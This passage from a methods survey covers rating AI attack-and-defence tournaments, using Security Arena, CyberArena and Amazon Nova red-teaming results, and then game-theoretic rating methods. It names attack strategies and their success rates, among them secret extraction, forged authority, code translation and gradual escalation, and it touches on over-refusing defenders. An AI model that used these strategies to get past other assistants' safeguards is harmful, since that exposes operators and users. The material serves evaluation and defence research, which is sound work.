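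CyberArena had 12 entrants, each a language model combined with a harness, the software that lets the model use tools. In each match, both entrants had to attack and defend one of 40 vulnerable services. Fourteen services came from established attack-and-defence competitions, and 26 came from publicly known flaws in open-source software.

The organisers fitted a latent ability model because the entrants faced opponents of different strength, which would have made counting wins unfair. The model infers each entrant's attack, defence and availability (how well it keeps its own service working) from the results. According to 机器之心, it also accounts for an entrant's speciality in a particular class of flaw, the round of the match, what happened in the previous round, and each service's difficulty and discrimination (how sharply it separates strong entrants from weak ones). The leaderboard shows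 each entrant's expected match score under the fitted model.

The first 48 matches were a random pilot that gave rough estimates of the abilities. The organisers then ran batches of 24, choosing the matches with the highest expected information gain, meaning those whose results should most reduce the uncertainty about the abilities. A match between two poorly measured entrants of similar strength gives much more information than one whose result the model can already predict. After each batch the organisers refitted the model with a Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable abilities and treats the uncertainty around them as a bell curve.

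By the 22nd batch the expected scores had almost stopped changing, even though Gemini 3.7 Flash had joined only in batch 15 and Claude Opus 5 in batch 18. More matches of the same kind would therefore not change the ranking much. The rating model could still be wrong, because the scores from a badly fitting model also stabilize as data accumulate.

### How well one ranking fits CyberArena

In CyberArena, entrants that attacked well also tended to defend well. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.85, compared with 0.14 in the negotiation tournament described earlier. With only 12 entrants, the 95% interval for CyberArena's correlation runs from about 0.54 to 0.96, and this ignores uncertainty in the ability estimates. Even so, a single ranking for both roles is a reasonable summary of CyberArena's results.

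The organisers also ranked the entrants with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which is the Elo formula fitted to all the matches at once. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was also 0.85. Tau is the share of pairs of entrants that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so about 61 of the 66 pairs were in the same order in both.

The two leaders were one of the five pairs that swapped places. GPT-5.6 Sol has the higher expected score, but Opus 5 won a larger share of its matches (86% to 83%) and comes first under Bradley-Terry. No other entrant won more than 59%. In the leaders' eight matches against each other, Opus 5 won three, lost two and drew three, and the difference between them is not statistically significant (p = 0.41). The swap is weak evidence against a single ranking, also because one method predicts a score with three components and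 the other predicts only who wins.

Neither the correlation nor the tau tests for cycles. Attack and defence abilities could fully explain every contest, leaving no matchup effects, whether their correlation was 0.85 or zero. The two rankings could agree even if there were cycles, because both methods reduce the same matches to a few numbers per entrant, which would hide a cycle. To test for matchup effects, the organisers would have to separate each match into its two attacks and check whether the abilities predict the results to within chance. With about seven matches per pairing, they could test the whole table by simulation but could not establish many individual cycles.

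Entrants had specialities, but except in cryptography, skill at attacking a class of flaw did not necessarily carry over to defending against it. A single rating, or even one rating per role, is therefore a poor guide to how an entrant will do on a particular service. The limited carry-over may, however, make cycles in the overall results less likely. Under an additive model, the favourite on a given service is the entrant with the larger total of attack and defence ability for that class of flaw. If specialists were strong in both roles, these totals would differ more from class to class, and so would the order of the entrants. Such differences in order produced the combined cycle in the chess, checkers and poker ratings.

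Speed of repair set the leader, GPT-5.6 Sol, apart from the other entrants. It deployed its first repair a median of 2.3 minutes into the opening round, compared with 3.9 to 12.3 minutes for the others. After losing a flag in one round, it lost another in the next round 44% of the time, compared with an average of 62% for the others. In one match it captured Claude Opus 4.8's flag within a minute and had repaired its own service half a minute later. Opus 4.8 found the same flaw and two variants, but deployed all its repairs together after 18.9 minutes. Fast repair helps against almost any attacker, so it should push results towards a single ranking.

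*SWE-Duel* (2026), a tournament in which coding agents set each other challenges, also ranks its entrants with Bradley-Terry ratings. Its ten original entrants each played one another once, for 45 matches, and a late entrant played five more against selected opponents. This may be enough for a rough ranking, but it is too few matches to look for cycles, since chance alone would make about 30 of the 120 trios of original entrants cyclic if the ten were equally strong and there were no draws.

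### Three models attacking and defending

Security Arena, the benchmark of Jain and colleagues, has a complete results table. The 105 battles in each cell consist of five in each of 21 tasks. These are the numbers of successful attacks:

| Attacker | Against Opus 4.6 | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opus 4.6** | 15 (14.3%) | 16 (15.2%) | 22 (21.0%) |
| **GPT-5.4** | 3 (2.9%) | 7 (6.7%) | 7 (6.7%) |
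| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 7 (6.7%) | 7 (6.7%) | 24 (22.9%) |

The table looks orderly. No attacker succeeds in half of its battles, so no cycle can occur at the 50% mark. Gemini is the weakest defender, or tied for weakest, against every attacker. Opus is the best attacker against itself and GPT-5.4, but Gemini does slightly better than Opus when Gemini is the defender.

That exception may be a matchup effect. The two-by-two test, with Opus and Gemini as attackers and GPT-5.4 and Gemini as defenders, gives a sum of 1.03, where ratings alone would predict zero. The standard error is roughly 0.58, so the sum is 1.8 standard errors from zero, which is weak evidence. A likelihood-ratio test of the whole table gives a statistic of about 6.6, below the 5% threshold of 9.5 for four degrees of freedom, so by the usual standard one rating per model in each role is enough for these nine cells.

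The standard error treats the 105 battles in a cell as draws from a single success rate, but each cell contains exactly five battles from each task, and the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. If only these 21 tasks are of interest, the relevant noise is the variation within each task. The standard error then falls to about 0.36, and the sum is nearly three standard errors from zero. If the tasks are treated as a sample of the many that an AI assistant might face, the standard error rises to about 0.9. Leaving out the support-ticket drafting task alone would change the sum from 1.03 to 1.84. Gemini therefore probably does have an unusual advantage against itself on these tasks, but the table is little evidence that it would have one on others.

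### Opposite weaknesses in two tasks

Much stronger effects appear within single tasks. In one task, the defender is a coding assistant that must not reveal a secret a previous user left in its context. In another, the defender summarises reviews of a conference paper, and the attacker, writing as the paper's author, forges evidence that the reviewers have raised their scores. In the original battles, Opus leaked the secret nine times in 15, and each of the other models leaked it once. The forgery fooled Gemini eight times in 15 and never fooled the others.

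Five battles per pairing are too few to trust a gap found by searching through 21 tasks. Jain and colleagues therefore ran two larger sets of new battles, one with all three attackers and one, in July 2026, with Opus as the only attacker. The figures are successful attacks out of 60:

| Task and attackers | Against Opus 4.6 | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Secret, all three attackers** | 30 | 6 | 3 |
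| **Forged authority, all three attackers** | 0 | 1 | 26 |
| **Secret, Opus attacking** | 38 | 14 | 12 |
| **Forged authority, Opus attacking** | 0 | 1 | 47 |

The reversal held both times. When tasks take the place of attackers and every cell gets an extra half a win and half a loss, the two-by-two sum for Opus and Gemini in the three-attacker set is 7.3, with a standard error of about 1.6.

The July battles contain a four-step cycle if "Opus attacking the secret" and "Opus forging authority" count as two attackers. With attacker win rates in parentheses, the secret attacker beats Opus (63%), Opus holds off the forger (0%), the forger beats Gemini (78%), and Gemini holds off the secret attacker (20%). Each rate's 95% interval excludes 50%. The evidence for this cycle is stronger than for most reported cycles because Jain and colleagues noticed the pattern in one set of battles and confirmed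 it in others.

The pooled table hardly shows any of this, partly because these tasks supply only ten of the 105 battles in each cell. More importantly, the reversal is between tasks and defenders, while the table compares attackers with defenders, and every attacker played every task equally often. In the three-attacker set, Opus and Gemini exploited both weaknesses at fairly similar rates: each extracted the secret from Opus in 13 of 20 battles, and their forgeries fooled Gemini 11 and 15 times. A weakness that both attackers exploit raises the average success rate against that defender without favouring either attacker. GPT-5.4 did worse in both tasks, with four successes against Opus and none against Gemini.

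If the rules had let each entrant choose its task, a specialist in secrets and a specialist in forgery would have produced a table much like the invented one in the first section. The tournament's rules therefore help determine whether a defender's uneven weaknesses show up as matchup effects. The pooled success rates, on which Opus looks safer than Gemini, are a poor guide for an operator whose system will mostly handle other users' secrets.

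A small change to a defender can remove the reversal. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defenders' instructions, telling them to trust the original material over later additions that contradict it. When Opus attacked, successful forgeries against Gemini fell from 13 in 15 battles to none. Across the three defenders, the secret leaked 18 times in 45 battles both with and without the paragraph. With it, Gemini did at least as well as Opus in both tasks, which removed the cycle. After only 15 battles without a successful forgery, the true rate could still be as high as 20%, but the result suggests that the organiser should treat a model with new instructions as a new defender.

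### What changes the order of the defenders

Across all tasks, attackers succeeded in 25 of 315 battles against Opus and 30 of 315 against GPT-5.4. Opus's lead as a defender is fragile because it comes entirely from the support-ticket task, where attackers succeeded eight times against Opus and 13 times against GPT-5.4. In the other 20 tasks, they succeeded 17 times against each model.

The limit on attempts also matters. If every battle had stopped after ten attempts instead of 15, Opus would have lost 23 battles and GPT-5.4 would have lost 21. Jain and colleagues also tried a broader scoring rule, which counts a forbidden item anywhere in the defender's output, including inside a refusal. Under that rule, Opus lost 48 battles and GPT-5.4 lost 34. Gemini comes last in every version, which is the only part of the defenders' order that the data support well.

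The same choices affect the apparent lead of defenders over attackers. Only three of the 945 battles succeeded on the first attempt, but 108 had succeeded by the fifteenth, and the total was still rising. Much of that growth seems to come from attackers learning from earlier attempts. In a separate test on three tasks, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers with the same number of attempts but no memory won none. Memory also helps defenders. With the same attack instructions, Opus succeeded in 57% of its attacks on defenders that started afresh at each attempt and in 31% of those on defenders that remembered the conversation. A net advantage from Security Arena therefore describes battles in which an attacker with memory has 15 attempts against a defender without it.

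### Replaying successful attacks

Jain and colleagues tested whether an attack that works on one defender works on all of them, in which case the defenders would differ mainly in how quickly an attacker finds it. They saved the input sequences from 62 successful battles and replayed each one three times against each of the three models.

| Model on which the attack was found | Replayed on Opus 4.6 | Replayed on GPT-5.4 | Replayed on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
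|---|---|---|---|
| **Opus 4.6** | 44% | 14% | 8% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 3% | 69% | 72% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 3% | 5% | 74% |

Overall, the replays succeeded 67.2% of the time against the original target and 11.8% of the time against the others. Part of this gap comes from selection, because Jain and colleagues chose attacks that had already succeeded against the original target. Attacks found on GPT-5.4 were an exception, since they worked on Gemini as often as attacks found on Gemini did. Attacks found on Gemini, however, rarely worked on GPT-5.4, so Gemini may share many of GPT-5.4's weaknesses and have others besides. Opus seems to differ from both, since attacks rarely transferred to it or from it.

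Attacks found on other models succeeded 2.7% of the time when replayed against Opus, 7.3% against GPT-5.4 and 40.3% against Gemini. The order matches the live battles, but the gap between Opus and Gemini is far wider. Opus looks almost safe in the replays, even though live attackers extracted the secret from it in half of their battles. An organiser who gives every defender the same frozen attacks will overrate a defender with unusual weaknesses if those attacks come from contests with other defenders.

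Using several attackers reduces this problem. Against each defender, the three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful inputs as the best of them did alone. But they also played three times as many battles, and nobody tested whether the best attacker would have found as many inputs if it had played that many battles.

### Twenty-two attackers and 21 defenders

Security Arena also held an open competition in March and April 2026, with 22 attackers and 21 defenders, including the organisers' baseline in each role. All entrants were harnesses running on the same model, gpt-oss-20b. This avoids a problem in Shen and colleagues' arena, where changing the target chatbot moved one defence's failure rate from 0% to 70%. The final rounds had 18,422 battles. The highest and lowest success rates differed by 23.3 percentage points among attackers and 26.5 among defenders,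 so the software around a model can greatly affect how well it attacks or defends.

Jain and colleagues report a Kendall's W of about 0.6 for the competition. This statistic measures how closely a group of judges agree in ranking a set of items, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Here the judges are 21 harnesses and the items are the 21 tasks, so the result means that a task that is hard for one harness to defend tends to be hard for the others. A single defender rating requires attackers to agree about which defenders are strong, and this result does not show that they do.

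For the three frontier models, W is 0.13, but this calculation reverses the roles, treating the tasks as judges and the three defenders as the items. The low value means that different tasks put the defenders in very different orders, as the secret and the forgery do. The values 0.13 and 0.6 are not comparable, because 0.6 measures agreement about tasks rather than defenders.

Jain and colleagues have released the competition's battle records, so anyone could use them to answer the question about ratings directly. Apart from pairings within the same team, every attacker met every defender about 42 times, twice in each task. The 22 attackers could serve as judges of the defenders, or an organiser could fit ratings and test for matchup effects as described earlier. At a success rate of 20%, each pairing has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, which is too wide to judge most pairings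 alone but adequate for a test across all 441. The fit should include a term for each task because tasks differ so much in difficulty.

A defender's rank can also depend heavily on how failed battles are scored. In 838 battles the defender crashed, timed out or failed in some similar way. The competition labelled all of these as attacker wins, but the later analysis excluded them. One defender, T10, failed in this way in about half of its battles. Attackers succeeded in 5.7% of its other battles, the lowest rate among the 21 defenders, but counting the failures as attacker wins raises the rate to about 53%, the highest of the 21. A failure that gives no answer may be harmless in a test of leaks but serious for someone who needs the service, so the organiser should publish both figures.

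A defender can also look strong by refusing everything. To check for this, the organisers gave the defenders ordinary requests during the development stage and had a language model judge the replies. Teams whose defenders stopped more attacks did not score noticeably lower on helpfulness, and the correlation between attack success rate and helpfulness was 0.09. The ordinary requests came from different tasks, and possibly from earlier versions of the defenders, so the organisers could have missed a trade-off.

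### Attack strategies in the Nova challenge

An attacker in a tournament is often a collection of strategies, and its average can hide what each one does. Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025), in *RedTWIZ*, describe one of the five attackers in the Amazon Nova AI Challenge and give its results for each strategy in the second tournament. This team came second of all attackers, at 34.9% after the adjustment for variety. The table gives the success rate of its four most-used strategies against each of the five anonymous defenders, with the number of conversations in brackets:

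| Strategy | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Defender 4 | Defender 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gradually extending harmless coding requests** | 25% (111) | 22% (32) | 17% (42) | 54% (37) | 12% (74) |
| **Asking the assistant to complete code** | 0% (2) | 29% (42) | 26% (31) | 54% (37) | 17% (69) |
| **Asking the assistant to translate code** | 43% (69) | 16% (74) | 63% (127) | 77% (73) | 20% (45) |
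| **Prompts steered by a trained network** | not used | 29% (49) | not used | 67% (48) | 8% (12) |
| **All strategies** | 30% (200) | 23.5% (200) | 47.5% (200) | 66% (200) | 15.5% (200) |

Of the four strategies, translation was the best against four of the five defenders and the worst against Defender 2. Comparing translation with completion against Defenders 2 and 3 gives a two-by-two sum of 2.31, with a standard error of about 0.65. This is good evidence that translation's advantage depends on the defender, even allowing for the fact that we picked this block from the table because it was striking. Whether the order reverses is less clear, because completion's 12-point lead against Defender 2 could easily be chance. Differences this large are more surprising because all five defenders started from the same base system.

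The numbers in brackets vary because a program chose which strategy to try each time. It used the upper confidence bound rule, which adds a bonus to each strategy's observed success rate and picks the strategy with the highest total. The bonus is larger for strategies that have seldom been tried. A strategy that fails its first few trials by bad luck may not be tried often enough afterward to correct its rate, so low rates in cells with few trials are unreliable.

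The uneven numbers of conversations also distort the overall success rates. The steered strategy succeeded in 43% of its conversations and code completion in 29%, but 44% of the steered strategy's conversations were with Defender 4, the weakest, compared with 20% of code completion's. Against Defender 2, both succeeded 29% of the time. To compare strategies, an organiser has to look at each defender separately or give each defender equal weight.

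Choosing strategies in this way helps most against a defender with uneven weaknesses. In simulations, Horal and colleagues compared adaptive choice with using every strategy equally often. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate rose from 29% to as much as 70.5%. Against Llama 3.1 8B, which was vulnerable to nearly everything, it rose only from 78% to 85%. An attacker that can switch strategies therefore does reasonably well against defenders with quite different weaknesses, so the team's results only partly reflect the matchup effects of its individual strategies. This may be one reason the Nova tables contain no four-step cycles. A tournament between single-strategy attackers could produce much less orderly results, even with the same defenders.

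Another test by Horal and colleagues avoids the problem of adaptive choice, because the attackers wrote their prompts in advance and did not adapt them to the defender. Prompts that extended harmless coding requests succeeded 31.5% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 77.5% against Amazon Nova Pro. Prompts that extended harmless questions about security succeeded 53% of the time against Claude and 44.5% against Nova Pro. Each model was more vulnerable to a different set of prompts, and the four rates form a four-step cycle.

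The reversal is convincing if each rate comes from about 200 conversations, as the half-point steps in the figures suggest. With samples of that size, chance alone could explain why 53% and 44.5% differ from 50%, so the evidence for the cycle is not convincing. The team's own automated judges scored these conversations. In tests, the judge for harmful code missed a quarter of the real cases, and the judge for harmful explanations missed about a third. If either judge missed more cases in one model's replies than in the other's, the true reversal could be smaller or larger.

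Tables like these will be harder to interpret from rankings alone in the second edition of the challenge. According to Amazon's *Call for Proposals*, the organisers will rank defenders on the usefulness of their coding assistants as well as on security. Attackers will earn credit for finding weaknesses, for the usefulness of the applications their simulated users build, and for how human those users seem. One attacker could therefore outrank another without succeeding more often against any defender. Identifying matchup effects will require the attack success rate for each pairing, reported separately from the other scores.

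## Ratings based on game-theoretic equilibrium

Averaging over the results table weights every opponent equally, even those no one would choose. Equilibrium methods weight each opponent by how often a well-informed rival would choose it, and most of them produce the same ratings no matter how many clones enter. Their drawbacks are that a few cells of the table can determine the ratings and that the strongest entrants often tie.

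### Solving the invented table

Suppose an attacking side can use A1 or A2 in each match, a defending side can use D1 or D2, and neither sees the other's choice in advance. The attacking side wants a high attack success rate and the defending side wants a low one, so the game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss.

Neither side can safely stick to one option. If the defenders always use D1, the attackers will use A1 and succeed 90% of the time. The defenders will then switch to D2, the attackers to A2, and the defenders back to D1, following the four-step cycle. Each side therefore has to mix its options unpredictably.

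Let x be the share of matches in which the attackers use A1. Their success rates are

against D1: 0.9x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.2 + 0.7x

against D2: 0.3x + 0.6(1 − x) = 0.6 − 0.3x

Defenders who know x will use whichever of D1 and D2 gives the lower rate, so the attackers do best by making the two rates equal. This happens at x = 0.4, where both rates are 48%. Let y be the share of matches in which the defenders use D1. A1 then succeeds at a rate of 0.3 + 0.6y and A2 at 0.6 − 0.4y. These rates are equal at y = 0.3, where both are again 48%.

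Attackers who use A1 40% of the time succeed at least 48% of the time whatever the defenders do, and defenders who use D1 30% of the time hold attackers to at most 48%. The equilibrium value is therefore 48%, which gives defence a net advantage of two points, whereas the simple average gives it none. Linear programming, a standard technique, finds the two mixes for larger tables in a fraction of a second.

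The attackers use A1 less than half the time, even though A1 averages 60% and A2 averages 40%. A1's share is the one at which the defenders cannot gain by switching, so it does not measure how strong A1 is.

If a second copy of A1 enters, the value does not change, because the attackers can split the 40% between the two copies in any way. This property is called clone invariance, and the simple average lacks it. A new kind of attacker can raise the value but never lower it, because the attackers don't have to use it. Likewise, a new defender can lower the value but never raise it.

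### Who commits first

The figure of 48% depends on neither side seeing the other's choice. The same four success rates give very different results if one side has to commit first:

| What each side knows | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| The defender commits to one strategy and the attacker replies | 60% |
| Both sides mix and neither sees the other's choice | 48% |
| The attacker commits to one strategy and the defender replies | 30% |

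A defender that has to commit first should choose D2, because the best attack against D2 succeeds 60% of the time and the best attack against D1 succeeds 90% of the time. An attacker that has to commit first should choose A1, which the defender can hold to a 30% success rate. Relative to a 50% success rate, the side that moves second is ahead by 10 points when it is the attacker and by 20 points when it is the defender.

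Defenders can announce that they use D1 30% of the time and still hold attackers to a 48% success rate, but randomising helps only if attackers cannot find out which defender is running in a particular match before they attack. If they can, they succeed in 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 60% = 69% of matches, which is worse for the defenders than always using D2.

The right order of moves depends on the timescale. Within a conversation, a chatbot reads the prompt before it answers, so the defender moves second. *MAGIC* (Wen, He et al., 2026) models the contest this way and criticises earlier work for treating the two choices as simultaneous. It proves that if a safe reply exists for every prompt, a defender that always replies optimally is always safe. Training only approximates such a defender, and a defender that misreads the attack loses the benefit of moving second. Over weeks, the order is usually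 reversed because a company releases one assistant and attackers then study it, so the 60% figure applies.

Sometimes it makes no difference which side chooses first. In the nine-cell Security Arena table, Claude Opus 4.6 is both the best attacker and the best defender against itself. Neither side gains by switching models, even if it knows the other's choice, so the value of the game is the success rate in that cell, 14.3%, compared with an average of 11.4% over the whole table.

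### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues introduced Nash averaging, which rates an attacker by its average success rate, with each defender weighted by its share of the defenders' equilibrium mix. In the invented table, A1's rating is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 30% = 48%, and A2's is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 60% = 48%. A third attacker that succeeded 30% of the time against D1 and 40% against D2 would be rated 37% and would not enter the attackers' equilibrium mix. If a new defender joined and every attacker beat it 95% of the time, the attackers' simple averages would all rise, but their Nash averages would stay the same.

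A game can have several equilibria. If A1 is entered twice, the attackers might use one copy 40% of the time and the other never, or use each 20% of the time. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the equilibrium with the highest entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is each entrant's share. This is the most even equilibrium, and here it gives each copy 20%. All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, so this choice affects only the published shares and sometimes the ratings of entrants outside the mix.

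The ratings also depend on the scale used for the results. Balduzzi and colleagues use log-odds when programs play each other and scores when agents face tasks. Using log-odds for the invented table gives A1 a share of 37% and D1 a share of 26%, and puts defence about 10 Elo points ahead. Success rates are easier to interpret, because their weighted average is the share of attacks that would succeed.

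If a tournament has every entrant play both roles and merges the results, the value of the resulting game cannot be used to measure the net advantage of attackers or defenders. Both sides choose from the same list of entrants, so the game is symmetric and its value always indicates an even contest, however easy attacking is.

### α-Rank

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, replace the equilibrium with a simulated process of evolution. There is one population for each role, and at first every member of a population uses the same strategy. Occasionally one member tries another strategy at random. The newcomer either takes over its population or dies out, with a chance of taking over of

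(1 − e^(−αg)) / (1 − e^(−αmg))

Here g is the gain from the new strategy against the current opponent, m is the population size and α sets how strongly gains matter. If g is zero, the new strategy's chance of taking over is 1/m. When α is large, a new strategy almost always takes over if it is an improvement and almost never does otherwise. The α-Rank score of a combination of strategies is the share of time the process spends there in the long run.

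In the invented table with a large α, the process starts at A1 against D1, moves to A1 against D2, then A2 against D2, then A2 against D1, and returns to the start. It spends 25% of its time in each pairing, so A1 and A2 tie, as do D1 and D2.

α-Rank always gives a unique ranking. It also handles games that have more than two roles or are not zero-sum, where finding a Nash equilibrium can take an impractical amount of computing. Its computing time grows only polynomially with the number of combinations of agents, which is 462 for a tournament of 22 attackers and 21 defenders.

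However, clones change the scores. If a copy of D2 enters, a random newcomer among the defenders is more likely to be a version of D2, and the process leaves the pairing of A1 and D1 twice as fast. A1's share of the time falls to 43%, A2's rises to 57%, and the attack success rate averaged over time drops from 50% to 44%. An organiser would therefore have to remove clones before computing the scores.

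α-Rank can still be a useful second opinion. Bailey (2025), in *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains*, reported it beside Elo for language-model agents that edit their own instructions after discussions. These agents beat the unedited versions on both measures, so that result does not depend on Elo's assumptions alone.

### Deviation ratings

Attack and defence are not always zero-sum. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) analyses attacks on the data that vehicles use to train a shared model. The attacker's payoff is its chance of success minus the cost of attacking, and the defender's is the reduction in that chance minus the cost of defending. When both costs are high, both players can end up worse off, so Nash averaging, which assumes a zero-sum game, does not apply.

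Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, provide a clone-invariant method for such games. It uses coarse correlated equilibria. These are probability distributions over combinations of strategies in which no player would gain, on average, by ignoring the distribution and always using one fixed strategy. The average change in payoff from switching to a strategy is called its deviation gain. The method works in rounds:

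1. Find the distribution that makes the largest deviation gain as small as possible.
2. Record that gain as the rating of every strategy that cannot go lower, and fix it.
3. Repeat with the remaining strategies until all have ratings.

Each round is a linear programming problem, and there are at most as many rounds as strategies. Ratings are never above zero. In a two-player zero-sum game, a strategy's rating is its Nash average minus the value of the game, so all four entrants in the invented table have a rating of zero. The third attacker in the earlier example, with a Nash average of 37%, has a rating of −11 percentage points.

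Marris and colleagues prove that the ratings always exist, are unique and do not change when copies of a strategy are added. A strategy that does at least as well as another against every opponent never gets a lower rating. The ratings also stay the same if a player's payoffs are shifted by an amount that depends only on its opponents' strategies. However, subtracting the game's value removes the gap between the two sides, so the ratings can't measure net advantage. In a zero-sum tournament, the best attackers and the best defenders are all rated zero even if attacks almost never succeed, so the organiser has to report the value separately.

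### Voting methods

Lanctot and colleagues treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents. In a separate-role tournament, each defender can vote by ranking the attackers by their success rates against it, and each attacker can rank the defenders. Only the order counts, so voting works even when defenders use scoring rules that can't be compared.

Voting methods differ in what they guarantee. The ranked-pairs, Schulze and Kemeny–Young methods always choose a candidate that beats every other in a majority of the votes, if there is one. Of these three, only ranked pairs and Schulze are also unaffected when clones of a candidate enter. Borda counting, which awards points for each place in a ranking, has neither property, but it is the only one of the four methods to guarantee that if two separate groups of voters choose the same winner, the combined group does too. The Kemeny–Young method's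 computing time grows with the factorial of the number of candidates, which is about 10^21 for 22 attackers.

Lanctot and colleagues prefer maximal lotteries, which satisfy all three. For each pair of candidates, the organiser counts the votes that rank the first higher and subtracts the votes that rank the second higher. These margins are the payoffs of a zero-sum game, and the game's equilibrium mix of candidates is the result. To get a full ranking, the organiser removes the winners and solves the game again for the rest.

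Cloning a voter does change the result. In the invented table, D1 prefers A1 and D2 prefers A2, so the attackers tie, but adding a copy of D2 makes A2 the winner by two votes to one. Lanctot and colleagues defend this because copying a task is one way to give it more weight. In a tournament that anyone can enter, people can also change the attackers' ranking by entering more defenders.

More importantly, voting discards the size of the differences in success rate. D1's vote would be the same if A1 succeeded against it 21% of the time instead of 90%. Voting also doesn't measure the net advantage of one side over the other, because attackers and defenders never appear on the same ballot.

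| Method | An entrant's score | Unaffected by clones | Requires a zero-sum game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash averaging | Result against the opponents' equilibrium mix | Yes | Yes |
| α-Rank | Share of time in an evolutionary process | No | No |
| Deviation ratings | Gain or loss from switching to the entrant | Yes | No |
| Maximal lotteries | Share of a mix based on vote margins | Clones of candidates only | No |

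### One niche entrant can decide the value

Suppose we add a specialist attacker, A3, to the invented table. It beats D2 90% of the time and never beats D1. The average attack success rate falls from 50% to 48.3%, but the equilibrium value rises from 48% to 54%, so defence is ahead on the average while attack is ahead at equilibrium. The attacking side's equilibrium strategy now uses A1 60% of the time and A3 40%, and never uses A2.

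An all-round entrant can have just as large an effect. If Opus's secret and forgery attacks in the July battles on Security Arena again count as two attackers, and the defenders are Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the value is 41%. Adding GPT-5.4, which resisted both attacks fairly well, lowers the value to 22% and removes Opus from the defenders' mix.

Lanctot and colleagues found similar sensitivity in benchmark results. They applied Nash averaging to eight game-playing programs on 54 Atari games. Four programs tied for first, and the equilibrium gave weight to only four of the games. All nine voting methods they tried put Rainbow first among the same eight programs. When they added a human player and a program that moved at random, the human replaced one of the four leaders under Nash averaging, and only one game stayed in the equilibrium. On AgentBench, which tests language models on eight kinds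 of task, Nash averaging gave 86.5% of the weight to web shopping, the only task on which GPT-4 did not come first, so GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

This objection is stronger for benchmarks than for security. No opponent picks Atari games to make a program fail, but attackers look for the method that a defender handles worst, so a specialist that beats the most popular defender deserves a large weight. Even so, the organiser should recalculate the value with each entrant left out in turn. For the original invented table, this gives 20% without A1, 30% without A2, 60% without D1 and 90% without D2, so the 48% depends on every entrant.

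Adding more entrants of an existing kind cannot change the value, although adding a new kind can. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using 17 language models and 500 prompts. They added up to 500 duplicates of existing prompts, chosen to hurt Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model stayed first in their equilibrium rankings but fell sharply in the Elo ranking after 250 duplicates. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, which may explain why it came first, but not why the duplicates affected only Elo. The guarantee covers exact copies; near-copies changed the equilibrium rankings gradually.

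### Noisy cells

The equilibrium value is fairly robust to noise. If no cell is wrong by more than five points, neither is the value. With 30 matches per cell, the value of the invented table has a 95% margin of about 9 points, compared with 7.5 for the simple average. With 100 matches per cell, the margins are about 5 and 4, still too wide to distinguish 48% from 50%.

The mixes and ratings are less stable. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example that amounts to three players. The first beats the second 82% of the time, the second beats the third 82% of the time, and the first and third are almost even. If the third has a tiny advantage over the first, the results form a cycle and all three get the same rating. If the first has the tiny advantage, it becomes the only player in the equilibrium, and the second player's rating drops by about 260 Elo points, though its own results have not changed.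 In the Security Arena table, when Opus attacks, Opus defends better than GPT-5.4 by a single battle in 105. One more successful attack on Opus would make the two defenders equal. With two more, GPT-5.4 would replace Opus as the defender in the equilibrium, but the value would rise only from 14.3% to 15.2%.

Noise can also bias the value, because the equilibrium favours entrants that were lucky. If ten attackers each have a true win rate of 50% against the only defender and play 30 matches each, the luckiest will win about 64% of its matches on average, and the equilibrium will use only that attacker. The organiser can avoid this bias by using half of the matches to choose the mixes and the other half to measure their success rate.

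α-Rank has a similar problem when α is large, because it depends only on which of two success rates is higher. Rowland and colleagues prove how many matches are enough to get all these comparisons right. For the invented table, where the smallest relevant gap is 30 points, their formula gives about 130 matches per cell for 95% confidence. If the smallest gap were five points, it would give about 4,600. This is a cautious guarantee, but with finite values of α their simulations of soccer and poker tournaments still took around 1,000 matches per combination to give reasonably accurate scores.

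### Missing pairings

A success rate has to lie between 0% and 100%, and raising any cell can only raise the value or leave it unchanged. The organiser can therefore fill a missing cell with 0% and then with 100% to find the range of possible values:

| Pairing left out | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| A1 against D1 | 20% | 49% |
| A1 against D2 | 42% | 90% |
| A2 against D1 | 45% | 60% |
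| A2 against D2 | 30% | 60% |

The organiser would still know which side is ahead only in the first case. These ranges are wide, but they show how much is unknown, which Elo ratings fitted to the same three cells do not.

In a larger table, the organiser can confirm an equilibrium without filling every cell. The cells needed are the results of every attacker against the defenders in the mix, and of every defender against the attackers in the mix. If 22 attackers and 21 defenders have an equilibrium with three of each, 120 of the 462 cells are enough. The remaining cells, where both the attacker and the defender are outside the mix, cannot affect the value. The organiser does not know the mix in advance, but can find a provisional one from early results and concentrate later matches on the cells needed to check it.

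Rowland and colleagues do something similar for α-Rank. Their scheduler keeps playing the combinations whose order is still uncertain and stops when the confidence intervals no longer overlap. If two strategies are exactly equal, as clones are, no such scheduler is guaranteed to stop.

The reduction in judgements can be considerable. To fill a full table for 17 models, Liu and colleagues collected eight judgements on each prompt for every pair, more than half a million in all.

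### Ties at the top

Every entrant in an equilibrium mix has the same Nash average, because if one did better than the others, its side would use it more. A1, A2, D1 and D2 therefore all score 48%, so the scores are little help in choosing a prize winner. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 20 entrants on the 54 Atari games, the human player tied with the best programs.

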